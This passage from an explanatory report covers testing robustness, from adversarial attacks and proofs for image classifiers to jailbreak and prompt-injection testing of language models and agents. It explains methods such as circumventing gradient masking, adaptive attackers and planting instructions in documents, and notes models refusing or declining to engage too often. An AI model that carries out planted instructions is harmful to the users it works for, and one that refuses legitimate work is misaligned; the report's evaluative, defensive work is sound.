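where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ stands for the move back into the ball.

Suppose a tiny classifier in the benefit system decides whether an applicant has ticked a box. It uses the brightness of two pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates the score $s=2x_1-3x_2+0.33$. A positive score means "ticked". The box is in fact ticked, so the attacker wants a negative score and can use $-s$ as the loss. Its gradient is $(-2, 3)$, so each step darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. With $\varepsilon=0.03$ and $\alpha=0.02$, the attack runs as follows:

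| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| After step 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Step 2, before the move back | 0.46 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Step 2, after the move back | 0.47 | 0.43 | −0.02 |

The score is now negative, so the classifier reports an empty box, although neither pixel has changed by more than 0.03.

Larger pictures let an attacker change the score more. In a linear classifier like this one, the attacker can lower the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes, which is $0.03\times5=0.15$ here. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If the weights' average size were 0.1, changes of 8/255 to each value could move the score by about 9.6.

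Real networks are not linear, so the gradient changes during the search, and the search can stop at a picture that is bad for the classifier but not the worst. Athalye and colleagues ran each search until it settled, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. They believe the choice of search method matters far less than taking many steps.

### When the attack fails but the classifier is still weak

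Suppose the developers of the tick-box classifier add a defence that rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before the classifier uses it. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero, PGD never changes the starting picture, and the testers record perfect robustness. But the classifier is still vulnerable to small changes that PGD cannot find. For example, another ticked box has pixels of 0.46 and 0.44, which round to 0.5 and 0.4 and give a score of 0.13. If the attacker changes each pixel by 0.02, to 0.44 and 0.46, they round to 0.4 and 0.5 and the score falls to −0.37.

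Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence can cause it. Rounding and similar operations destroy the gradient or make it wrong. Random changes to the input make the gradient differ from one run to the next. Processing the picture in a long loop before classifying it can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use.

They also built an attack for each case. The attack on rounding computes the score with the real rounding step but calculates the gradient as if that step weren't there. In the example, this gives $(-2, 3)$ again, and a single step of 0.02 produces the wrong answer. The attack on randomness averages the gradient over many random draws. The attack on a long loop rewrites the search in terms of other variables, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

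Athalye and colleagues applied these attacks to nine defences accepted for a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the threat models that the defences' designers had chosen. Without added adversarial training, six of the seven left the classifier with an accuracy of 9 per cent or less. Adversarial training with PGD, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a change of 0.031 (about 8/255).

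Testers can often recognise masking from results that would be impossible if the attack were working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change.
- Random guessing finds wrong answers that the gradient search missed.
- A much larger permitted change does not raise the success rate.

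A defence can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. Athalye and colleagues said so when they gave their list, but other researchers began to treat passing it as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against this, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network.

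A better test is an adaptive attack, which testers design against the particular defence they are testing. The result still depends on their skill and effort. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and circumvented all of them. This shows that a designer's own adaptive attack can be too weak. It is not an estimate of how many published defences fail, because the team picked the thirteen for what readers could learn from them.

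### AutoAttack and RobustBench

When each research team chooses how to attack its own defence, a high score may only mean that the attack was weak. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Three follow gradients, while the fourth tries random square patches of colour without using gradients, which makes it useful against gradient masking. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool and says its designers call it "user-independent".

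RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare defended image classifiers. *RobustBench*, the paper behind it, reports that AutoAttack found more failures than almost all of the evaluations that the defences' designers had originally published. Because developers can tune a defence until it beats a fixed attack and no other, the leaderboard's maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks, and want to show the best known figure for each model.

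They also restrict which models may enter. The leaderboard is meant for networks that have usable gradients, draw no random numbers and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These conditions exclude the three causes of masking that Athalye and colleagues described. The maintainers think the excluded defences often just make gradient attacks harder, but RobustBench accepts them if they have a provable guarantee.

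*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 defended models on the leaderboard. The table gives the most robust model in each category, with accuracies in per cent.

| Pictures and permitted change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average under AutoAttack, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 53.44 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 76.36 |
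| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 32.12 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 46.69 |

CIFAR-100 has small pictures like CIFAR-10's, but a hundred classes. The permitted change on ImageNet is half as large as on CIFAR-10, so the table can't show which task is harder to defend. All four leading models use the same technique from 2024, and the leaderboard has no models newer than that, so the figures don't show how well an image model built in 2026 would do.

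Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 91.0 per cent on ImageNet. They outperform the defended models partly because the defended models use older or smaller designs, so Bunzel also compared each defended model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The defended models were still less accurate, by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because Bunzel found an exact match for every ImageNet model but had to use a related design for more than half of the CIFAR-10 models.

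Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Suppose attackers always succeed against the ordinary ImageNet classifier with 91.0 per cent accuracy, and all errors are equally bad. The most robust model then makes fewer errors overall only if attacks make up more than about 16 per cent of inputs. The authority probably receives far fewer attacks than that. It may still prefer the robust model, because one successful trick can spread to hundreds of applicants, while ordinary errors don't spread this way.

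### Attacks give an upper bound and proofs give a lower bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly for every permitted change. An attack can show that a picture does not belong in that share, because a single wrong answer is enough. It can never show that a picture does belong, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A proof that no permitted change alters the label works the other way round. If a verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, succeeds for 60 per cent of the pictures, robust accuracy is at least 60 per cent. For the same test pictures and the same ball,

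$$\text{proved accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Suppose a classifier labels 930 of 1,000 clean pictures correctly. An attack changes the label of 180 of them, and a verifier proves that 610 others are safe. Robust accuracy then lies between 61 and 75 per cent, with the remaining 140 pictures undecided. A stronger attack might lower the upper figure, and a better verifier might raise the lower one. The 75.28 per cent on RobustBench is likewise an upper bound on robust accuracy for the pictures tested. When Athalye and colleagues broke the seven defences, they showed that the upper bounds for those unchanged classifiers had been far too high.

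### Proof by bounding the network

If no pixel in the two-pixel classifier's input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the score can fall by at most $5\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.02$, the score stays at or above $0.13-0.10=0.03$, which proves that no attack of that size can succeed. At $\varepsilon=0.03$, the lowest possible score is $-0.02$, which is the score PGD found.

Proofs are harder for real networks because their units respond non-linearly. Most units in the networks that researchers verify are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, suppose a network has a single input $t$ between −1 and 1 and two such units, $h_1=\max(0,t)$ and $h_2=\max(0,-t)$. Its score is $1.5-h_1-h_2$, and the label is correct if the score is positive. The simplest verifier works out a range for each unit separately. Each unit can be as large as 1, so the verifier's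 lower bound on the score is $1.5-1-1=-0.5$, which is too low to prove the label correct. The true minimum is 0.5, because $t$ can't be positive and negative at once and so $h_1$ and $h_2$ can't both be 1.

One remedy is to bound each unit by a straight line in $t$ instead of by a single number. Over this range, $h_1$ is never more than $(1+t)/2$ and $h_2$ is never more than $(1-t)/2$. These two bounds always add up to 1, so the score is at least 0.5 and the proof is complete. Another remedy is to split the range at zero. $h_2$ is 0 when $t$ is positive and $h_1$ is 0 when $t$ is negative, and the score is at least 0.5 in both cases.

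The program α,β-CROWN combines the two. It carries linear bounds through the network and checks whether the lowest value is positive (*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026). If the result is inconclusive, it splits the region into smaller ones, a step called branch and bound, and repeats the calculation for tens of thousands of regions at a time on a graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes methods that only compute bounds, which may end with "unknown", from methods that keep splitting until they reach an answer or run out of time. Both kinds are sound, meaning they never report a proof of something false, provided the program contains no errors.

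A yearly competition, VNN-COMP, compares such verifiers on equally priced hardware. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports that α,β-CROWN had won four years in a row by 2024. It won again in 2025 and 2026. Vibecheck came second in 2026 and PyRAT third, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

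*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples in the main track. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on four sets of image classifiers, some of them from a secondary track.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
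| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

These shares are not estimates of robust accuracy, because the first three sets exclude pictures that a basic verifier could settle easily. The transformer set also excludes most pictures that PGD could break, which explains why it has no counterexamples. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, but they combine more kinds of non-linear operation, and the verifier had 100 seconds per case. VGGNet-16 is about 2,000 times larger, but some of its cases allow the attacker to change only a single pixel.

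Some verifiers report proofs of false statements. The 2025 competition included 50 cases with hidden counterexamples, so any proof reported for them was wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had proposed the set. NeuralSAT reported 12 false proofs and CORA reported 18. On CIFAR-100, the verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 cases. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 cases had both a reported proof and a counterexample. For larger networks, NNV's developers had added a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

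NNV nevertheless took first place on CIFAR-100 under one of the organisers' two sets of rules. A counterexample close to the boundary can succeed on one computer and fail on another, because computers round numbers differently. Under the rules where NNV came first, a counterexample had to succeed exactly on the organisers' own machine, and NNV lost no points. The other rules allowed a tiny tolerance, so all 19 conflicts counted as errors and NNV's score for CIFAR-100 fell to zero.

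For 2026, Ladner and colleagues dropped the tolerance on inputs because it enlarges the ball, so a verifier's proof and a counterexample can both be correct, but for balls of slightly different sizes. A counterexample that misses the required output by up to 0.0001 still earns its finder full points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another verifier's proof. They acknowledge that results for some cases near a boundary will still depend on the details of the computer. A developer who relies on a proof should therefore be suspicious of a margin close to zero, and ideally run a second verifier.

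ISO/IEC 24029-2 sets out a methodology for assessing the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, meaning mathematical proof techniques (ISO/IEC, 2023). It covers how to select, apply and manage these methods. Testers first define a domain, the set of inputs that the proof is to cover. The standard's contents list names four properties, each with its own criterion. Stability concerns whether the output stays the same across the domain, as in the proofs above, and sensitivity concerns how far it varies. Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the output, and reachability concerns which states a system can get into when a network controls it. The standard does not cover or replace attack testing.

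### Randomised smoothing

The benefit system's language model probably has billions of parameters, and a large image classifier may also be too big for a verifier to handle in reasonable time. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without examining the network's internals. Instead of classifying a picture once, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the top label has probability $p_A$ under this noise and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, the smoothed classifier's label can't change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

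$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so $R=0.25\times4.652$, or about 1.16.

This is because the noisy copies form a cloud around the picture. If an attacker moves the picture a distance $r$, the cloud moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the probabilities can't change much. In the worst case, $p_A$ falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$ and $p_B$ rises to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$. In the example, both reach one half when $r$ is 1.16. At any shorter distance, the original label is still the most probable.

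A radius of 1.16 covers changing one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, a distance of 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, it allows a change of about 5/255 to each. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the same radius allows less than 1/255 each. The ImageNet ball on RobustBench allows 4/255 per value and contains pictures at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 6.1, so the guarantee would cover only a small part of it.

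Testers have to estimate $p_A$ from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If all of 100 noisy copies receive the same label, a tester can be 99.9 per cent confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius rises to about 1.9, but the system has to run the network 100,000 times for one picture. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues reported an ImageNet classifier with a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the authority would have no guarantee if it ran the underlying network once per page to save time.

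### Do real attackers stay inside a small ball?

Most real attackers have no reason to keep their changes tiny, as Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018. Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which covers inputs designed to make a model err, sets no limit on the size of the change. The stop sign attack used black and white stickers that any driver could see. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues printed a colourful patch that, placed beside a banana, made a classifier label the banana a toaster. The same year, a team including Athalye made a plastic turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. Their search averaged over many viewpoints, the same method later used to break the randomised defences.

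None of these attacks fits inside the balls on RobustBench. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 5 per cent of a typical ImageNet picture, but it can change a pixel by all 255 steps, while the leaderboard's ball allows only 4. Changing each colour value in the patch by half the scale moves the picture an $\ell_2$ distance of about 43, far outside the smoothing radius of 1.16. A proof for the small ball remains correct but doesn't cover the patch.

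Researchers who use small balls can defend them as a minimum test. If the attacker can make every change in the ball and others too, the true $R_{\text{attack}}$ can't be lower than the figure for the ball, so a classifier that fails the small test also fails the larger one. This argument holds for an applicant who uploads a PDF, because they control every pixel, but not for one who posts a paper form, because a printer and scanner would blur or erase a pattern of 4/255. Attacks on physical objects can lose their effect in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that most published road-sign attacks had no effect on commercial cars.

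RobustBench's maintainers defend the small ball differently, citing work in which models trained for it also handled kinds of change not seen in training better, or were a better starting point for new tasks. That is a reason to study the small ball, but the benefit doesn't extend reliably to every other change. Athalye and colleagues point to earlier evidence that training only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks gives limited robustness when the attacker's changes are measured in another way.

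For the benefit system, a tester could run AutoAttack on the tick-box classifier as a quick first check on uploaded files, and use a verifier to prove what it can about this small network. The tester would then search among changes that applicants could really make, such as stamps, stickers, odd fonts and faint print, and measure how often they succeed against the whole system after printing and scanning. No standard formula describes that set of changes, so the result will be an upper bound on robust accuracy, without a proven lower bound.

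## How are language models and agents tested against hostile text?

An attacker can send a language model any text the system accepts, and no verifier can check every possible text, so testers have to search for ones that make the model fail. They also have to decide what counts as a failure, because a message can have thousands of acceptable replies, whereas a road sign has only one correct label.

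### A hostile user or a hostile document

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants something that the developer has trained the model to refuse, such as working malware. The people harmed are usually outside the conversation. The attack succeeds if the reply would really help someone do the harm, which can be hard to determine. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

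In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for a user, who is usually a victim of the attack. The landlord's letter with the faint print is one example. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes another, EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data without any action by the user. The attack succeeds if the model carries out the planted instruction, but the result can look normal. The benefit system recommends approval many times a day, so a judge who saw only the recommendation would find nothing wrong. Testers have to compare it with the recommendation for the same application without the planted text. With an agent, they can check whether it took a particular step, such as sending a file to the attacker's address.

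OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report for that model, calls these attacks "indirect". It also describes "direct" prompt injection, in which a user tries to override the instructions of the business that runs the service. If the authority put a chatbot on its website, an applicant who talked the chatbot into revealing how the authority picks cases for fraud checks would be carrying out a direct injection against the authority. The two kinds need separate scores. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones.

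### Building a test

Testers begin with a list of goals for the attacker. The list in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, used it to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 8.19 per cent of the time overall but 45.6 per cent of the time on requests about psychological manipulation, so a list with more of those requests would have given the model a worse score.

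The testers then choose a fixed or an adaptive attacker. A fixed attacker sends every model the same prepared texts. This test is easy to run and repeat, and it shows whether an old weakness has returned, but the results depend on where the texts came from. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test uses texts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to score badly. To check whether GPT-6 Astra had learned to resist only the attackers used in its training, OpenAI took half of the texts from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

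An adaptive attacker reads the model's replies and changes its approach. The attacker is usually another language model but can be a person. Success rates measured with fixed attacks understate the risk because a real attacker can respond to the defence. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of these defences, although most of the designers had reported success rates near zero.

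The budget is the number of attempts the attacker gets at each goal. In OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak test, a model passes at a budget of $n$ only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$ attacks. VentureBeat reports, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

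A judge then decides which attempts succeeded. Finally, the testers run the same system on harmless tasks, with its settings unchanged, to check whether it has become safer only by refusing more or doing less.

For the benefit system, the testers could take 200 archived applications that deserve refusal and plant an instruction in each. An attacker model sees the system's recommendation and can revise the instruction, with up to 20 attempts per application. Suppose the system correctly refuses 190 of the applications when they are clean, and the attacker gets it to grant 38 of those. The attack success rate is then 20 per cent for up to 20 attempts. The clean applications need 20 runs each as well, because a model whose answers vary will sometimes grant one by chance. The testers would also include honest letters that contain requests, such as a social worker's note asking the office to decide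 quickly, because a system that treats every request as an attack would delay those applicants for no reason.

Twenty attempts with feedback are more than one applicant gets in a year, but twenty is a reasonable number to allow in a test if applicants share letters that worked or somebody sells them.

### Results for three Anthropic models

Franco's attacker was an open-weight language model without safety training, and it ran without a human expert. It had access only to the text that the target models returned. The table shows the percentage of attempts that ended in a confirmed jailbreak for three classes of attack.

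| Class of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Persuasion, one try without feedback | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |

An "attempt" in the first row is a whole search on one harmful request, while in the last row it is a single disguised text, and each request was disguised in six ways. The gap remains when counting by request, because even if the 80 successful disguises against Opus 4.8 all belonged to different requests, they would cover only 1 per cent of the list. A tester who had used only the disguises would have thought Opus 4.8 almost immune. About half of the search's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step.

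Fable 5 scores well partly because it often returns no text. It returned some text for only 56.1 per cent of the attempts in the first two rows of the table, against 91.0 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 76.4 per cent for Fable 5.1. Among answered attempts, adaptive search succeeded at similar rates against all three models (10.1 per cent for Opus 4.8, 9.7 for Fable 5 and 12.1 for Fable 5.1). Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search comes largely from how often it declines to engage. This matters if Anthropic later makes the model answer more often. But an empty reply protects the victim as well as a refusal does, so the rates in the table better measure how much harmful text an attacker gets. Under persuasion, the gap remains even among answered attempts, with success rates of 3.1 per cent for Opus 4.8, 0.7 for Fable 5 and 9.5 for Fable 5.1.

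Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst, but Franco tested it with a different attacker model because the earlier one was no longer the strongest available. A stronger attacker would make any target look weaker, but it would not explain why successful searches on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 per cent with Fable 5 to 5.5 per cent with Fable 5.1. Franco trusts the direction of the overall change more than its size. Rerunning Fable 5 with the new attacker would show how much of the change came from the attacker, but nobody has done this.

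According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI also observed regressions in jailbreak resistance while preparing these two newer models, and adjusted what they refuse in response. A developer therefore can't assume that one version's robustness score applies to the next.

Outer safeguards can hide such a regression. A finished product often includes classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and replies. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests with the classifiers on and off, using requests about ways to evade biological screening. An early variant of the model rarely refused with the classifiers off, but every variant refused every request with the full production safeguards on. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing only the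 full product would have missed the problem, and the product would have relied on its classifiers to block these requests.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Tests can produce hundreds of thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so testers use other models to judge them. In Franco's study, a fast scorer flagged possible successes, and five models from five companies then judged each one. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of the five rated the reply harmful. The panel confirmed between 15.5 and 93.8 per cent of the flagged replies, depending on the target and the attack, so the scorer's own count would have been far too high in some campaigns. The panel judged only flagged replies, so the results leave out any harmful replies that the scorer missed.

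The five judges did not agree well. Four of them called between 58.3 and 66.5 per cent of the flagged replies harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash called only 20.0 per cent harmful. Those four agreed with one another on 81 to 89 per cent of replies, but with Gemini on only 53 to 59 per cent. The next table shows how the success rate, for search and persuasion together, changes with the number of votes required.

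| Model | One vote is enough | Four votes needed | All five needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39 | 5.76 | 1.37 |
| Fable 5 | 4.45 | 2.72 | 0.82 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91 | 8.19 | 4.11 |

Fable 5 performs best under every rule. Opus 4.8 is weakest if one vote is enough, and Fable 5.1 is weakest if four are needed. The unanimous figures depend heavily on Gemini, which rejected most of what the others accepted.

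Agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right, and Franco has not had people check the verdicts on a large scale, though a small manual check was reassuring. About a fifth of the confirmed replies opened like a refusal, but most of these went on to provide what the attacker had asked for. Judging them by their first lines alone would misclassify them as refusals.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, show how much a poor scoring method can distort test results. They sent 250 hostile prompts to each of seven small open-weight models (3 to 14 billion parameters) and scored the same replies in two ways. The first method used a program that looked for standard refusal phrases and counted most other replies as successful attacks. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B was the most vulnerable of the seven, with an attack success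 rate of 40.8 per cent. The second method used the language model Phi-4 to judge the replies. Llama-3.1-8B then had the second-lowest rate, at 18.4 per cent, and Mistral-7B had the highest, at 62.0 per cent.

Much of the difference came from punctuation. The program's list of phrases used straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals with curly ones. At least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 250 replies were refusals missed for this reason, which accounts for nearly 20 of its 40.8 percentage points.

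Phi-4 also has weaknesses as a judge. It received only the first 500 characters of each reply, it was one of the seven models under test, and its verdicts counted partial help as harmful. By this standard, 29.1 per cent of replies across all the models were at least partly harmful and 2.6 per cent were fully harmful. In a preliminary check, a person without expert training found much less harm than Phi-4 did.

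These choices help to explain why the two studies appear to contradict each other. Disguised requests were the most successful class in Niloy and Rahaman's seven-model study, at 62.3 per cent, but almost never worked in Franco's. Only 7.1 per cent of the seven models' replies to these requests were fully harmful, which is still about 40 times Franco's rate for Opus 4.8. The remaining gap probably reflects the seven models, which were much smaller and older than Anthropic's. An authority that runs a small open model on its own computers, perhaps for privacy, cannot rely on results for the largest models.

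### Prompt injection in agents

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how easily planted text could hijack an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public test in which agents handle simulated email, banking and similar tasks. The strongest built-in attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers, who play the part of attackers, then wrote new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The agent had not changed, so the 11 per cent result reflected the age of the attacks more than the agent's safety. In a separate trial with the same agent, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent.

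In 2025, Andy Zou and colleagues described a public competition in which participants sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attacks made an agent break its rules. That is only about 3%, but attackers could keep trying. The researchers turned the best attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming, and nearly all the models they tested on it broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

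Newer models do far better on that benchmark. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that single attacks succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for Opus 4.6. The success rate against Mythos Preview was still near zero at 100 attempts. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that tests models with Agent Red Teaming.

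A model with a near-perfect score on one benchmark can still be vulnerable in another test. In Anthropic's own test of agents that use a web browser, attacks on the same Mythos Preview succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time without safeguards, VentureBeat reports. The table lists this with other figures for indirect injection from 2026. The coding results come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. OpenAI publishes the share of attacks its models resist, so some of its figures have been subtracted from 100.

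| Model | Test | Attack success, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Anthropic, browser, per attempt | 31.5 |
| Opus 4.8, safeguards on | Anthropic, browser, per attempt | 0.5 |
| Mythos Preview, safeguards off | Anthropic, browser, per attempt | 5.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic, coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09 |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic, coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | 3.77 |
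| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | 2.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, indirect attacks | 0.21 |

Readers can compare rows that share a test. Anthropic's safeguards cut successful attacks on the Opus 4.8 browser agent by a factor of about 60, and Fable 5 resisted attacks on coding work better than Opus 4.8 did. The average success rate of attacks on OpenAI's models fell by a factor of 18 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded nearly 14 times as often as attacks on GPT-6 Astra, so buyers of GPT-6 Sol can't rely on Astra's score.

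The two companies' figures, 0.21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, can't be compared because they come from different attackers, tasks and safeguards, and nobody knows how either model would do on the other's test. Tests can also differ in whether they count successes per attempt or per environment. If an attacker makes 20 attempts in each of ten environments and succeeds once in each, the rate is 5 per cent per attempt and 100 per cent per environment.

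Even one company's figures can be hard to compare over time. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in its coding test, but the later Opus 4.8 did not. The two percentages don't show whether the model had become weaker or the test had become harder. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

OpenAI runs its injection tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also trains its models to resist, so the models may resist GPT-Red's attacks better than other attacks. Outside tests like Gray Swan's help to check this. TechRepublic cautions that the GPT-5.6 percentages measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

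None of these figures covers the newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) the same month. Anthropic's two models are the same network with different safeguards against misuse, so even a current score has to be reported with both the version and the configuration.

### The cost of refusing too much

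Testers use the set of harmless tasks to measure over-refusal, the share of legitimate requests that a model declines. They also check whether an agent still completes the user's task, because an agent can avoid every injection by refusing to open documents.

Models that better resist harmful requests sometimes also refuse more legitimate ones, but this trade-off isn't inevitable. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones.

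Safeguards outside the model can over-refuse as well. Those on Fable 5 pass queries on some sensitive topics to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and that they trigger in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure includes sessions in which the safeguards were right to step in, so it does not measure over-refusal alone.

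Many studies of defences do little to test whether the defences also block harmless requests. Niloy and Rahaman tried four defences on two models. The most consistent was a standing reminder to refuse harmful requests, which lowered the attack success rate from 50 to 10 per cent on Mistral-7B and from 45 to 5 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. They did not measure how many harmless requests the models refused after the reminder, so part of the gain may come from over-caution. They tested the other three defences on ten harmless prompts, and the defences blocked none. A filter that blocks one harmless request in ten would pass that test about a third of the time. The success rates were based on 20 attacks per model and scored by the judge that missed curly apostrophes.

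Even a low rate of over-refusal matters when attacks are rare. Suppose the authority receives 100,000 honest applications a year and 50 with planted instructions. A filter that holds back 2 per cent of the honest applications delays 2,000 applicants to catch at most 50 attackers. That may be acceptable if a caseworker clears each case within a day, but hardly so if families wait a month for money.

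### Limiting the damage

Even a low success rate means that some attacks work. One response is to have the software around the model limit what a hijacked model can do. The authority could let the benefit system read only the current applicant's file, give it no way to send email, and leave every payment to a caseworker. Even a successful injection then couldn't make the system send out other people's records.

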